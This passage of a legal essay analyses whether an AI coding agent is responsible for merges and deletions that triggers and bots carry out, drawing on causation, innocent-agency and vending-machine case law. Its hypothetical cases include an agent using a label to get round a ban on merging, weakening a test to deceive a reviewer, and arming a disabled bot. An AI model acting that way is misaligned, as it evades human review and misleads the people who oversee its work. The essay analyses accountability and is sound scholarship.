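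In the running example, the trigger owner is in much the same position as the diesel company that left its tap unlocked, because any agent can attach the label and no human reviews the merge that follows. A company that wants its permission rule to prevent harm has good reason to adopt the broad *Empress Car* test, under which the owner and the agent can both be causes. The narrower test in *Kennedy* seems fairer for assigning blame.

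### Whether a trigger can break the chain

The central argument for treating triggered actions as the agent's own is that only a free choice breaks the causal chain between an act and its result. A trigger makes no choices, so the agent's act stays connected to the result when the trigger fires.

Simester's account of direct causation gives this some support. A direct cause works through a continuing series of physical reactions that a forensic scientist could trace, and no later act can break that series. Direct causation does not depend on fault. The actor Michael Massee caused Brandon Lee's death by firing a wrongly prepared prop gun on a film set, although he was blameless. Where two separate series meet, as with the assault and the tide, causation is indirect, and foreseeability matters.

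A label that starts a bot looks like part of a single series of causes. Prow's merging program searches for matching pull requests every minute whatever anyone does, so an agent that adds a label there puts its change in the path of a process that is already running. Under Simester's scheme, foreseeability might then matter for Prow but not for a bot that responds to events, although the agent does the same thing in both cases. Simester was writing about bullets and tides, and the distinction seems a poor basis for rules about software.

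The argument's main weakness is that the trigger owner did make a free choice, by deciding that labelled pull requests should merge. The usual reply is that this choice came too early to be an intervening act, which must fall between the first actor's conduct and the result. Hart and Honoré had in mind a person who exploits a situation that someone else has created, but the owner built the bot before the agent started writing the change. The owner's choice is therefore a background condition, like the dry grass on which somebody drops a match.

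The reply shows that the owner's choice is not an intervening act, but it does not show that the choice is unimportant. "Background condition" is a poor description when the owner foresaw exactly this use. If the owner had written in the bot's instructions that the coding agent would label its clean-up work and that these changes should merge at once, the owner would resemble a bank customer with a standing order. The customer makes the payment, even though they decided on it months ago and the bank sends it automatically on the set date.

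We can also treat the owner as the first actor and the agent as the later one, and ask whether the agent's label breaks the causal chain that began with the owner. Under Hart and Honoré's principle it cannot, because the agent, like the bot, is not a person. We can therefore trace responsibility back through both machines to the owner, and the principle gives no reason to treat the agent rather than the owner as the source of the merge.

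Williams held that responsibility rests with the last human to exercise a free choice. In the running example, this may be whoever asked for the unused code to be removed. That person may never have heard of the bot, and hardly made an informed decision to delete a column that was in use.

An owner's foresight matters more to whether the agent broke a rule. If the ban on merging exists to stop merges that nobody in authority wanted, a merge the owner planned for is outside the risk the ban is meant to prevent. But the owner would need to have foreseen this kind of change, and an owner who expected spelling corrections did not plan for migrations. The bot's owner may also lack the authority to accept risks on behalf of whoever runs the pipeline.

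On Simester's account, an omission cannot by itself be an intervening act, so an owner who notices the waiting merge after the agent has acted and leaves it alone does not break the chain of causation. An administrator who lowers the number of required approvals while the pull request is waiting performs a new act. If the administrator knows what the change contains and wants it merged, the merge looks like the administrator's own act.

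### When a person approves the change

When a review is required, a human decides after the agent acts, and that decision can be an intervening act. Kennedy prepared the heroin that killed Bosque, just as the agent wrote the migration that deletes the column, but Bosque's decision to inject himself made the death his own doing in law. A reviewer makes the same sort of decision if they read the migration, know that the billing program uses the column and that approval leads to deployment, and approve it anyway.

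Most approvals will be less informed than that. A reviewer who understands the code but does not know about the pipeline has agreed to the merge but not to the deployment. Mistake is one of the exceptions in *Kennedy*, so the deployment would still be connected to the agent. Deception is another, and it covers a reviewer who relies on a test that the agent has weakened.

It is less clear whether a reviewer must also know why the agent wants the merge. In a criminal case called *Field*, a man who wanted another man dead encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky. The victim knew he was drinking whisky, but the Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction, accepting that his choice was uninformed because he did not know why the man had offered it. On that reasoning, a reviewer who had read every line of a change would still be uninformed if they did not know that the agent was using the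 review to get round a ban. *Novus Actus and Beyond* finds the reasoning strained, since the killer's purpose did not change the drink. It would treat the purpose as a separate reason to hold the first actor responsible for a result he was trying to bring about.

Careful approval does not always break the chain of causation either. In *Wallace*, a woman threw acid over her former partner, leaving him in constant pain. He asked for euthanasia in Belgium. Doctors there confirmed that his request was voluntary and met the legal conditions, then ended his life. The Court of Appeal let the murder charge go to a jury, which convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that the doctors' decision should not break the chain, because they were providing a lawful medical service in response to injuries she had inflicted. A reviewer whose only job is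 to confirm that a change meets fixed conditions may be in a similar position.

Medical cases also suggest how to treat someone who approves a change without opening it. When a doctor negligently treats the victim of an attack, the attacker often remains responsible, and the doctor may be liable too. The chain of causation did break in one case, where the stab wound had mostly healed and the treatment was "palpably wrong". By analogy, a careless approval usually makes another person responsible without relieving anyone else of responsibility. Since people accept nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts, a click alone is weak evidence that the person knew what would follow. When Copilot's review feature gives the approval, no human makes a decision, so the approval cannot be a free act in Hart and Honoré's sense.

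### How people assign causality to humans and AI

Because judges appeal to common sense, ordinary people's judgments about such chains matter. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with UK and US participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after a user's request. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and how far it could have foreseen the result, and also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party.

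In the first experiment, the user asked the AI only to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose to hack a bank. Participants rated the AI at 80 for causality and the user at 42. The table gives average causality ratings from the second experiment, which varied how much the AI decided for itself, and the third, which swapped the roles of human and AI.

| Scenario | Who gave the instruction | Who carried out the hack |
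|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hack and the AI obeys | Human, 82 | AI, 62 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | Human, 51 | AI, 80 |
| The AI orders the hack and a human obeys | AI, 56 | Human, 84 |
| The AI asks for money and a human chooses to hack | AI, 27 | Human, 93 |

Whoever carried out the hack received the higher rating in every row except the one where an AI followed a human's explicit order. Carro and Lagnado contrast that row with an earlier experiment on two humans, in which participants generally picked the person who carried out the act. They suggest that people saw the obedient AI as lacking autonomy. Participants' causal judgements evidently involved more than a but-for test, because they rated the user as more causal than the obedient AI even though they thought the loss about equally unlikely without the user (24 out of 100) and without the AI (22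 out of 100).

The fourth experiment added the AI's developer, who had either ignored worrying security test results or never run the tests. Participants rated the developer as highly causal. When the AI had chosen the hack itself, adding the developer significantly lowered the causal ratings of the user but not of the AI.

The fifth experiment comes closest to a chain of machines, because it split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the tool scored 78 for causality, the model 69 and the user 25. When the user had ordered the hack, the user scored 89, the tool 57 and the model 52, and the difference between the tool and the model was not statistically significant.

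These results give some support to the view that responsibility for what a trigger does lies with whoever set it off. Carro and Lagnado suggest that when the middle link in a chain works like a predictable mechanism, people assign responsibility to the earlier actor. A merge bot is more predictable than any AI in the experiments. But none of the experiments tested a fixed rule that fires when its conditions are met. Even the separate tool retrieved passwords and made transfers on its own, and the obedient AI still scored 62. All the stories also involved a deliberate crime, so they provide little evidence about how people would judge an agent that deletes a column by mistake. The developer's high ratings suggest that participants might blame a trigger owner who had skipped an obvious check, but no experiment compared such an owner with an AI agent.

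### The five cases

In Case 1 (unaware), the label is a but-for cause of the lost column, and no free human act comes after it, although the agent's plan had counted on a human review. If the chain is direct in Simester's sense, the agent caused the loss blamelessly, as Massee caused a death. If foreseeability matters, the loss is too remote from anything the agent had information about. It is much less remote for the trigger owners. An agent attaching a label is an ordinary event in a software company, so under the *Empress Car* test the owners would have caused the loss even if nobody had foreseen this particular accident.

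The merge in Case 2 (intended) is connected to both the agent and the owner. The owner's earlier choice does not break the chain of causation, but it means the owner asked for the merge, so the merge is probably outside the risk that the ban on merging addresses. If the agent misjudged whether the column was in use, that mistake is still a cause of the loss, and it would have been the same mistake if a human had merged the change by hand.

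In Case 3 (detour), the merge is more clearly attributable to the agent than in Case 2, although the label is identical, because the agent aimed at the merge that the ban was meant to prevent. English criminal courts often hold that intended consequences are never too remote. *Novus Actus and Beyond* defends this view by arguing that someone who aims at a forbidden result already has every reason not to act. The loss of the column is a further consequence, and the agent did not want billing to fail, so that loss still has to pass the tests of foreseeability and scope of the risk.

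In Case 4 (faked condition), the agent's side loses most of its arguments that other people's choices caused the loss. The owner agreed to merge changes that pass real tests, and this one did not. A reviewer who trusted the green check was deceived. The agent also had a warning that the billing program needed the column, so the loss was foreseeable as well as connected to the agent's act. An owner who lets agents edit the tests that check their own changes may still be a second cause, particularly now that weakened tests are a known problem and hardly extraordinary.

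In Case 5 (self-armed), the owner's last decision was to leave the bot switched off, so the argument that the owner had chosen the merge in advance fails. No human choice came between the agent arming the bot and the column being deleted. Whoever wrote the bot's rule supplied only a background condition, but whoever left its settings open to the agent is closer to the company that put no lock on its tap.

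## Innocent agency: committing an act through another

Someone who acts in ignorance usually does not break the chain of causation. Criminal law sometimes goes further and treats the ignorant person's act as the act of whoever brought it about. An innocent agent is a person who lacks the guilt an offence requires and through whom someone else commits it. That other person is guilty as a principal, meaning the one who did the act, rather than as a helper.

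The doctrine fills a gap in the old common law, under which a helper could be guilty only if someone else was guilty of the crime itself. Lanham's *Accomplices, Principals and Causation* (1980) describes a 1592 case in which a man passed off poison as a fertility drug and was elsewhere when the victim drank it. He could not be an accessory, because nobody else had committed a murder, so the court held that he had committed the murder himself.

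The term "innocent agent" is misleading, because an innocent agent need not represent anyone or have anyone's authority. In the High Court of Australia's *Pinkstone v The Queen* (2004), an appeal about drugs sent by air, two of the judges wrote that the word "agent" here "serves no purpose other than to confuse", and they preferred "instrument". "Instrument" is also clearer in the running example, where it may refer to an AI agent, a bot or a human reviewer.

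### Poison and air freight

In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse a vial of poison, said it was medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse didn't, but her five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, part of an official guide to Australia's federal criminal code, explains that the law treats the boy's act as the act of the baby's mother. Since she intended the death, she was guilty of murder.

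The mother had counted on the nurse and had not planned on the boy's involvement. She was still responsible, because the poison killed the person she meant it to kill. An AI agent is in a similar position if it adds a label expecting one bot to merge its change and a different bot merges it, because the merge it intended still happened.

*White v Ridley* (1978) concerned when an innocent agent stops being the defendant's instrument. White sent a box with cannabis hidden inside from Singapore to Australia by air, and the airline did not know about the drug. After arriving in Australia, White suspected that he was under surveillance and tried to stop the box from leaving Singapore. He failed, the airline delivered it, and a court convicted him of importing the cannabis. According to a later account by the High Court of Australia, the majority's decision depended on whether White had done everything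 reasonably necessary to prevent the import, and a change of mind alone was not enough.

The same standard suits an AI agent that learns what the label does while it can still turn off auto-merge. If the agent only posts a comment asking people to wait, its effort resembles White's failed attempt, because the bot will not read the comment and the change will merge. An agent that learns what the label does and then does nothing has moved from Case 1 (unaware) towards Case 2 (intended), even though it did not know this when it added the label.

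Pinkstone's own case involved a different kind of interruption. He handed a box containing methylamphetamine to an airline in Sydney, addressed to a man in Perth. Police in Perth, wearing the airline's uniforms, found the box in the cargo area and gave it to the man who came to collect it. Pinkstone argued that he was guilty only of an attempt because the police had supplied the drug.

Justices McHugh and Gummow accepted part of this. They attributed the airline's acts to Pinkstone because the airline was unknowingly carrying out his plan, but they did not attribute the officer's act of handing over the box to him. Their main precedent was an 1841 English case in which a man invited a servant to help rob the servant's employer. The man was not guilty of burglary because the servant, who had told the police, let him in at their request.

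Pinkstone lost anyway, by four judges to one. The statute defined "supply" to include "send". He had sent the drug once the airline had flown it to Perth and unloaded it, so it did not matter who stood at the counter afterwards.

Both parts of that reasoning apply to software. Suppose a security team notices the agent's label, understands what the change contains, and lets the merge proceed to see what the agent does next. By analogy with the police officers, the team has made the merge its own act. American courts might disagree, since in a 2013 case one appeals court said a defendant could be guilty even if she had acted through a government agent.

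The point about "send" is more useful to a company writing rules. A rule that agents may not merge covers adding the label only if something like innocent agency makes the bot's merge count as the agent's. A rule against sending a change for merging without human review doesn't depend on that doctrine, because the agent breaks it by adding the label, whatever the bot does later.

### How statutes put it

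United States federal law has had a written version of the innocent agency rule since 1948. Under section 2(b) of Title 18, in the United States Code's *Principals* (2011), anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as a principal if the act would be a federal offence when "directly performed by him or another". The revision note explains that this removes all doubt that the rule covers a person who causes an essential part of an offence "by an innocent agent or instrumentality", even if that person deliberately avoided the final act. Case 3 (detour) is close to the situation the drafters described, since the agent causes the forbidden merge without using the merge command.

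Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.2 Aiding and Abetting (18 U.S.C. § 2(b))* (2025), a model instruction for juries in the western states, anyone who causes an essential part of an offence may be as guilty as if they had done that part themselves. According to the court's comment, a defendant with no duty to speak can even be guilty through inaction, as long as the person they used had such a duty.

To convict someone of an offence committed through another person, courts require two kinds of intent, according to *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The defendant must have purposely caused the other person's act and must have had the state of mind that the offence requires. For a false statement, the defendant must have intentionally got someone else to make the statement while knowing that it was false.

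*United States v. Giles* (1937), one of the decisions the revision note relies on, shows that a defendant can be guilty without directing the innocent person to act. Giles was a bank teller who hid shortages in his cash by holding back deposit slips from the bookkeeper, who then made false entries in the ledger in good faith. An appeals court overturned his conviction because he had never directed anyone to make an entry. The Supreme Court restored it, holding that he was as guilty as if he had made the entries himself. An AI agent that controls what a trigger receives is in much the same position as Giles, because it can produce a false result without touching the system that records it.

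Australia's section 11.3 separates the requirements more clearly. A person commits an offence through another if two things are true:

- The person has the required fault element, such as intention or dishonesty, for every physical part of the offence.
- The person procures conduct by someone else that would have been an offence if the person had engaged in it.

The Attorney-General's Department explains in its guide that to procure conduct is to cause it intentionally. This definition is an awkward fit for *Michael*, the guide's main example. The mother intended the baby to die but did not know that the boy would find the vial, so it is hard to say that she intentionally caused what he did. A court could describe his conduct more generally, as giving the baby the poison, and say that she intended somebody to do that. The same choice of description arises when a trigger that an agent did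 not know about deploys the agent's change. The general description fits if the agent wanted the change deployed by whatever means, but if it expected a human to decide whether to deploy, the deployment was not intentional under any description.

A prosecutor need not prove that the person used as the instrument was innocent. In one American case, a doctor wrote an addict 500 improper prescriptions for morphine over two years, and the addict filled them at various pharmacies. The court refused to make the doctor's guilt for the sales depend on what each pharmacist knew, because it would then have depended on which pharmacy the addict happened to use.

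### Causing and helping

The best-known explanation of why it matters whether the person in the middle is innocent comes from a 1985 article by Sanford Kadish, an American criminal lawyer. As Capps summarises it, people generally do not commit a crime by bringing about a result if someone else's voluntary act is part of the causal chain. A person who hires a killer has not killed anyone, because the killer chose to do it. The law of complicity exists for such cases, and holds the hirer guilty of the killer's crime.

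An unknowing airline or a small child makes no such choice about the crime, so the law can treat the first person as having caused the result. On this account, innocent agency is a matter of causation, and complicity is not needed to explain the first person's liability.

The classification affects how much intent the law requires. Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, points out that people can be guilty of causing harm recklessly, as in manslaughter, but that liability for helping with another person's crime normally requires intention. He imagines an employee, ill in bed, who needs some papers from his employer's safe and gives the combination to a known burglar. The burglar later comes back and steals the cash. The employee knew of the risk, but the law would not usually treat him as an accomplice. One reason, Kadish suggests, is that ordinary life would become difficult if we had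 to worry about every crime our lawful acts might lead others to commit.

That reason is much weaker when the intermediary is software, because a user who gives an AI agent too much access is not relying on another person to obey the law. If the agent counts as an instrument, the user's recklessness may be enough for an offence that requires only recklessness. If courts treated AI agents as wrongdoers in their own right, the user would look more like the employee with the safe and would be harder to convict. People who want to hold users accountable therefore have a reason to be wary of calling AI agents responsible.

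If ordinary causation does all this, a separate doctrine may be unnecessary. Peter Alldridge, a British criminal lawyer, rejected the doctrine, and Glanville Williams's *Innocent Agency and Causation* (1992) defended it. Williams argued that the doctrine makes the instigator the perpetrator, not an accessory to something that was not a crime, and that lawyers should use it only where they can properly regard the innocent person's act as the instigator's. Causation can deal with the cases the doctrine does not reach, so there is no need to choose between the two.

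Alldridge (1992), in *Common Sense, Innocent Agency, and Causation*, replied that existing law already covered situations involving complicity. He also objected that the version in a draft criminal code for England and Wales stretched words far beyond their natural meaning.

Alldridge's worry about language seems right for workplace rules. An employee who reads "the agent may not merge" will probably picture the agent pressing the merge button. Discipline or a contract claim based on a much wider reading would be unfair to someone who configured the agent in good faith. Williams also seems right about the underlying judgement, because nobody would accept "the bot merged it" as an excuse from a person who labelled the change to get it merged. A company can address both points by stating in the rule that causing a merge counts as merging.

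### Acts that nobody can do through another

The doctrine of innocent agency is hard to apply to some verbs. Lanham finds it unconvincing to say that someone who forces a prisoner to flee has escaped from prison through an innocent agent. In a Colorado case, a back-seat passenger held on to a victim's wrist while the car dragged the victim 120 feet. The statute covered only whoever drove or operated the car. The driver apparently did not intend to assault anyone, and the court held that the passenger could not be guilty as an accessory. Lanham thinks the law should convict in such cases because the passenger caused the prohibited act, whether or not we would call the passenger a driver.

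Merging is not personal in this way, since what matters is that the code ends up in the main branch. A person can therefore break a ban on merging through an instrument such as a bot. But a manager who gets a bot to approve a change has not reviewed it, just as a student who sends a friend to an exam has not sat it. A rule that requires a person's review therefore cannot be met through an instrument.

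Other offences apply only to people with a particular status, and the American and Australian provisions treat these differently. In an American case, the unlicensed son of a licensed gun dealer sold a gun without making the required record. A federal appeals court held that he could be guilty of causing his unknowing parent to fail to keep the record. The words "or another" in section 2(b) support that result. The Australian provision, section 11.3, applies only if the conduct would have been an offence had the defendant engaged in it. A person who is not an official and threatens an official into abusing a public office is therefore not guilty of the offence that only officials can commit.

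A company may have a rule that its merge bot must never merge a migration without the database team's approval, but no such rule for its agents. An agent that gets the bot to break this rule has also broken it under the American approach, but not under the Australian one. To bind the agent under the Australian approach, the company would have to write the restriction into the agent's own rules.

### A person working through an AI agent

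A person who uses an AI agent to carry out a crime is responsible for it. If an employee tells the coding agent to destroy the billing data, and the agent does it through a label, a bot and a pipeline, the employee destroyed the data. Section 11.3 does not strictly apply, because it refers to the conduct of "another person", but it is hardly needed to hold the employee responsible. Williams described an innocent agent as "a mere machine whose movements are regulated by the offender". The comparison depends on treating what a person does through a machine as their own act, and the doctrine extends that treatment to what a person does through an innocent human.

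The length of the chain does not matter much either. Lanham describes someone who forces a witness to give false evidence in a capital trial, and the accused is convicted and executed. If the witness is guilty of no crime, the person who forced the witness could be guilty of murder through a series of innocent agents: the witness, the judge, the jury and the executioner.

This example also shows that an instrument can contribute authority as well as force, which matters because the pipeline used its own token to delete the column. The judge and the executioner had legal powers that the person who threatened the witness lacked, but the killing was still that person's act. The argument depends on that person's murderous intention, though, and the user who asked for unused code to be removed did not intend to harm anything. The doctrine therefore cannot make that user guilty, however directly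 the request led to the loss.

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal lawyer, proposed applying the doctrine to AI in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). His first model treats the AI system as an innocent agent and its programmer or user as the perpetrator. If a programmer writes software that makes a factory robot burn down the factory, the programmer is guilty of arson. Hallevy accepted that this model does not fit a system that commits an offence based on its own accumulated experience, or one that nobody designed or used for that offence. These cases include most of what worries companies about AI agents.

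For some of these cases Hallevy turned to a second model, based on the rule that accomplices are liable for the natural and probable consequences of a crime they assisted. Programmers or users could then be liable for an offence they did not intend but should have foreseen. Kadish had already criticised that rule as applied to humans. In one of his examples, a Californian told his men to get information from someone "at any cost", and one of them shot the person dead. The court upheld the first-degree murder conviction of the man who gave the order, although he had not planned a killing. Kadish objects that the rule lets courts punish people for mere negligence and convict them of crimes when they lacked the state of mind those crimes require.

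The instruction is uncomfortably similar to what people type to coding agents. But the Californian was already guilty of encouraging an assault, whereas a user who asks for a tidier repository has encouraged no crime. The rule's weak justification depends on that existing guilt, so it would not cover such a user.

Hallevy's third model would make the AI system itself criminally liable. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch replied in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that modest changes to criminal law and civil liability for people would be better than punishing machines. If no one has a guilty mind, the remaining problem is mostly deciding who should compensate for the harm.

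### An AI agent working through a trigger

In the second application, the AI agent takes the mother's place and the bot takes the child's. The causal half of the doctrine fits well, because a bot that checks for a label is at least as passive as any human instrument. The mental half is a problem because the law created innocent agency to convict a guilty person who acted through an innocent one, and there may be no guilty person acting through this bot.

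The two kinds of intent that American courts require can still help sort the five cases. In the table, we assume that the agent's information and aims can substitute for knowledge and intention, and we judge each case as we would if a human had done the same.

| Case | Did the agent purposely cause the merge? | Would a human in its place have had a guilty mind? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unaware) | No | No |
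| 2 (intended) | Yes | Probably not, since the owner invited such merges |
| 3 (detour) | Yes | Yes, if they understood that the ban covered this route |
| 4 (faked condition) | Yes, if it knew that a pass leads to a merge | Yes, because they knew that the test no longer meant anything |
| 5 (self-armed) | Yes | Only if they knew that someone had meant the bot to stay off |

The answers in the middle column can come from the agent's instructions, its plan and the documents it had read, without any view on whether an AI agent can be guilty. A company could therefore adopt only the causal half, and treat a merge the agent purposely caused as the agent's own when deciding whether it broke its limits. This would cover Case 2 as well as Case 3, which may be more than the company wants.

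The analogy fails in the last column, which is about blame. A human would have been guilty in Case 4, but it does not follow that the agent or its user is. The user cannot be guilty on the basis of the agent's state of mind, because each version of the doctrine requires the person at the start of the chain to have a guilty mind themselves.

### The reviewer who was deceived

Suppose the repository did require a human review, and the agent weakened the test before asking for one. The reviewer sees a green check, believes that nothing uses the column, and approves. This reviewer is a clear example of an innocent agent. Justice Gibbs said in *White v Ridley* that the doctrine covers an instrument "of sound mind and full understanding" who does not know the true facts and believes the act is lawful.

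In an American case described by the Congressional Research Service, a defendant set out to get a fraudulent driving licence from a government office. The appeals court held that it did not matter whether the clerk who produced it shared the criminal intent or was "merely an innocent pawn". The UK AI Security Institute reported that a reviewer was deceived into approving a change during an evaluation disclosed in summer 2026. Like the clerk, the reviewer had an authority that the deceiver lacked and used it on the basis of false information.

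A reviewer who noticed the weakened test and approved the change anyway would not be innocent. If both were human, the reviewer might then be the principal and the person who weakened the test an accessory. The log would show the same approval whether or not the reviewer noticed the weakened test, so an investigator would need to find out what the reviewer saw.

In *Pinkstone*, Justice Kirby, who dissented on the result, said that innocent agency serves both to excuse people who took part in a crime without being culpable and to convict those who were responsible for it. When an AI agent deceives a reviewer, the doctrine still excuses the reviewer, who did not knowingly approve the loss of the column and should not take the blame merely because theirs is the only human name on the approval. But it supports a conviction only if some person intended the deception.

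## Machines that respond when conditions are met

A merge bot cannot consent to a change because it only checks for a label and then acts, whereas a reviewer misled by a weakened test still consents by approving the change. Courts have dealt with such machines since the 1880s, usually in cases where someone had obtained goods or money from one and the court had to decide whether its owner had agreed to hand them over.

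### A metal slug and a closed account

The machine in *R v Hands* (1887) was an "automatic box" that sold cigarettes. A customer put in a penny and pushed a knob, and a cigarette came out onto a bracket. The accused put in a worthless piece of metal that worked the box just as a penny did, and took the cigarette. *Defrauding a Robot Circa 1887* (Grimmelmann, 2015) quotes Lord Coleridge, the Chief Justice, who thought this was clearly larceny, the old common-law form of theft in which a person dishonestly takes someone's property without consent and means to keep it. Coleridge reasoned briefly that the means of getting the cigarette out were fraudulent and that the accused took it.

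PastPaperHero's *Regina v. Hands*, a summary for law students, explains this more fully. The owner had agreed to part with a cigarette in return for lawful coin, and a slug is not payment, so the cigarette still belonged to the owner when it landed on the bracket. This goes further than Coleridge did in that passage, but it is hard to see another reason why the box's delivery would not count as the owner's consent.

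Lawyers cite the English case *Davies v Flackett* (1973) for the view that nobody can deceive a machine, because it has no mind. The machine's lack of a mind doesn't matter for a charge of larceny, which depends on whether the owner consented.

*Kennison v Daire* (1986) is a harder case because the accused used a genuine card and PIN. According to StudentVIP's *Criminal Law and Procedure Exam Notes*, he closed his bank account but kept his cash machine card, and later used it to withdraw $200. The machine was offline, so it could not check the account. The bank had programmed it to pay out when offline to anyone with a card and the matching PIN.

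The High Court of Australia upheld the conviction for larceny, rejecting the defence's argument that the bank had consented to the withdrawal by programming the machine to allow it. The argument was a reasonable one, because somebody at the bank had decided what the machine should do when it could not check an account, and the machine did that. The bank had made the fraud easier to commit, but the machine had no authority to give the bank's consent, and the judges thought it unreal to suppose that the bank had agreed to pay people who no longer had accounts.

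Police in Perth relied on similar reasoning years later. According to Stacks Law Firm's *My ATM overpays* (2013), they charged 19 customers who had allegedly taken $217,000 from cash machines while maintenance kept the machines from checking balances.

Prosecutors still have to prove that the owner did not consent. In Ireland, a man withdrew €13,600 during a fault at Ulster Bank that let customers take out unlimited amounts without reducing their balances. The Irish Examiner's *Case over ATM withdrawals dismissed* reports that the judge dismissed the case partly because the prosecution had not proved that the bank existed or that the money was taken without its consent.

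### Two million dollars overdrawn

Luke Moore opened a savings account with St George Bank in March 2010. He used it to receive welfare payments and repay his mortgage, and he noticed that the bank kept paying after the balance fell below zero. By the time the bank closed the account in August 2012, he had overdrawn it by more than $2.1 million. Gregoire and Nedim, writing on a law firm's website, list an Aston Martin, a Maserati, a boat and a frisbee signed by Amy Winehouse among his purchases.

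A jury convicted Moore of fraud and of dealing with the proceeds of crime, and the judge sentenced him to four and a half years. In *Moore v R* (2016), the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal acquitted him of both charges.

The case depended on how New South Wales' *Crimes Amendment (Fraud, Identity and Forgery Offences) Act 2009* defines "deception". Fraud requires a deception by which someone dishonestly obtains property or a financial advantage, or causes a financial disadvantage. Section 192B extends "deception" to include getting a machine, such as a computer, to produce a response that the person is "not authorised to cause it to make". The conduct must be intentional or reckless. The definition therefore removes the old difficulty that machines have no minds to deceive, and the question becomes whether the person was authorised to cause the response. Stacks Law Firm reports that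 Alex Steel, a law professor, thought a person who exploited a faulty cash machine in New South Wales might now face charges of both fraud and theft.

Moore had not lied. He used his own name, and the bank sent him statements that recorded every debt. The prosecution therefore had to rely on the extended definition and show that he lacked authority to make the bank's systems pay.

The obstacle was the bank's own booklet of terms, which stated that the bank had no obligation to let customers overdraw, but that if it did, the customer would pay a fee and interest, repay the overdrawn amount immediately, and cover any legal costs of recovering it. The bank calculated interest daily, which the court took to mean that the bank expected some customers to stay overdrawn for a while. Stacks Law Firm points out that no clause barred an overdrawn customer from making another withdrawal.

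The prosecution replied that Moore had broken the terms by not repaying immediately. Justice Leeming did not accept this, because the bank had kept lending to Moore and charging him, which Leeming thought was consistent only with consent. The bank had charged Moore a $9 fee for each of the 50 overdrafts.

The court still readily found that Moore had acted dishonestly, and Leeming warned that the "bank error in your favour" of board games is a very poor guide to the law, which has long allowed people to recover money paid by mistake. But fraud required deception as well as dishonesty. The result is not intuitive, and 69% of voters in an online poll on Stacks Law Firm's page about the case thought the bank's side had won.

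Moore could overdraw his account by two million dollars because a bank officer had accidentally given it a status that skipped the usual staff approval of each overdraft. The bank had still consented to the withdrawals, because its agreement with Moore provided for overdrafts and set a price for them. In *Kennison*, the bank had deliberately chosen the program that paid, but it had not consented, because Kennison had closed his account and no longer had an agreement under which the bank would pay him.

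The reasoning in *Moore* seems weak where Leeming treated fees and interest as signs of consent, because those charges were presumably automatic too. If a cash machine's payment of $200 does not amount to the bank's consent, it is odd that a billing system's $9 charge does. Justice Fagan had better evidence for at least some of the transactions, because bank staff had to enter the periodic payments by hand. The written terms are even stronger evidence, since people at the bank wrote them and offered them to customers.

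### From a met condition to permission

An owner who cannot stand beside a machine has to choose a condition that the machine can check as a substitute for what the owner cares about. The cigarette box responded to any piece of metal of the right kind, whether or not it was money. The offline cash machine could match a card with a number, but it had no way to check whether the person was still a customer.

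Someone who meets a machine's condition usually also has the owner's permission, so nobody needs to distinguish the two. But the machine's response shows only that someone met the condition. Whether that person had permission depends on what the owner had agreed to, which was a sale for a penny in *Hands* and payment to account holders in *Kennison*.

The principle can also protect whoever sets off the machine. If the owner agreed to the response, the person had permission, even if they were taking advantage of the agreement or the owner later regrets it. In Moore, the clearest example, St George plainly did not want to lend two million dollars to a man on welfare payments, but an owner's private wishes are not enough to take permission away.

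Investigators therefore need evidence of the agreement that is separate from the machine's response. They could look at written terms, notices on the machine, or what the owner did after learning how people were using it. The program is also evidence, and often good evidence, because owners generally program machines to do what they want. The defence in *Kennison* mistakenly treated the program as conclusive.

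### The person who sets the trigger

A machine's owner may also have to answer for what it does, as cases about spring guns show. These guns fire when someone disturbs a wire. In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), Holbrook had lost valuable tulips to thieves, so he set a spring gun in the walled garden where he grew them and put up no warning. Bird, a young man who climbed the wall in daylight to catch a neighbour's stray peahen, touched the wire and was badly wounded in the knee. The court held Holbrook liable. The missing warning mattered, because in *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820) an English court had refused compensation to a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in the wood he entered.

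In the American case *Katko v Briney* (1971), intruders had repeatedly broken into an empty farmhouse that the Brineys owned in Iowa, so Edward Briney rigged a shotgun to fire when anyone opened a bedroom door. Katko came to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door, and lost much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award. Property owners may not use a mechanical device to do what they could not lawfully do in person, and the Brineys could not lawfully have shot someone to protect old bottles and jars.

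That is close to a general rule that triggered actions should be treated like direct ones, although it applies to the person who sets the device. Neither Bird nor Katko had permission to be where he was, and both won their cases. An owner can therefore be responsible for what a device does even when the person who triggered it was in the wrong. If the agent in the running example had no permission to cause the merge, that would not by itself excuse whoever built the bot.

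The comparison is limited because a spring gun does what its owner built it to do when it injures someone, whereas nobody builds a merge bot to break a billing program. The spring-gun cases show that an owner's absence is no excuse, but not that every trigger owner is to blame for an accident.

Courts have also cleared an owner because a machine made the sale. The High Court of Australia's *Spence v. Ravenscroft* (1914) concerned a New South Wales law that punished anyone who "trades or deals" on a Sunday. Ravenscroft owned coin-operated cigarette machines on a company's steamships and paid the company for the space. One Sunday in October 1913, a constable bought a packet from a machine on one of the ships. The magistrate dismissed the charge, holding that an inanimate machine could not be Ravenscroft's agent and that nobody had served the constable in person.

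Three of the four High Court judges agreed with the result. Chief Justice Griffith, who read their judgment, started from the presumption that a criminal law concerns something a person personally does or fails to do. If the day matters, the person must do it on that day. Sunday observance laws had always concerned personal conduct, so Ravenscroft, who had filled the machine before Sunday, committed no offence unless he did something on Sunday that involved human labour or attention.

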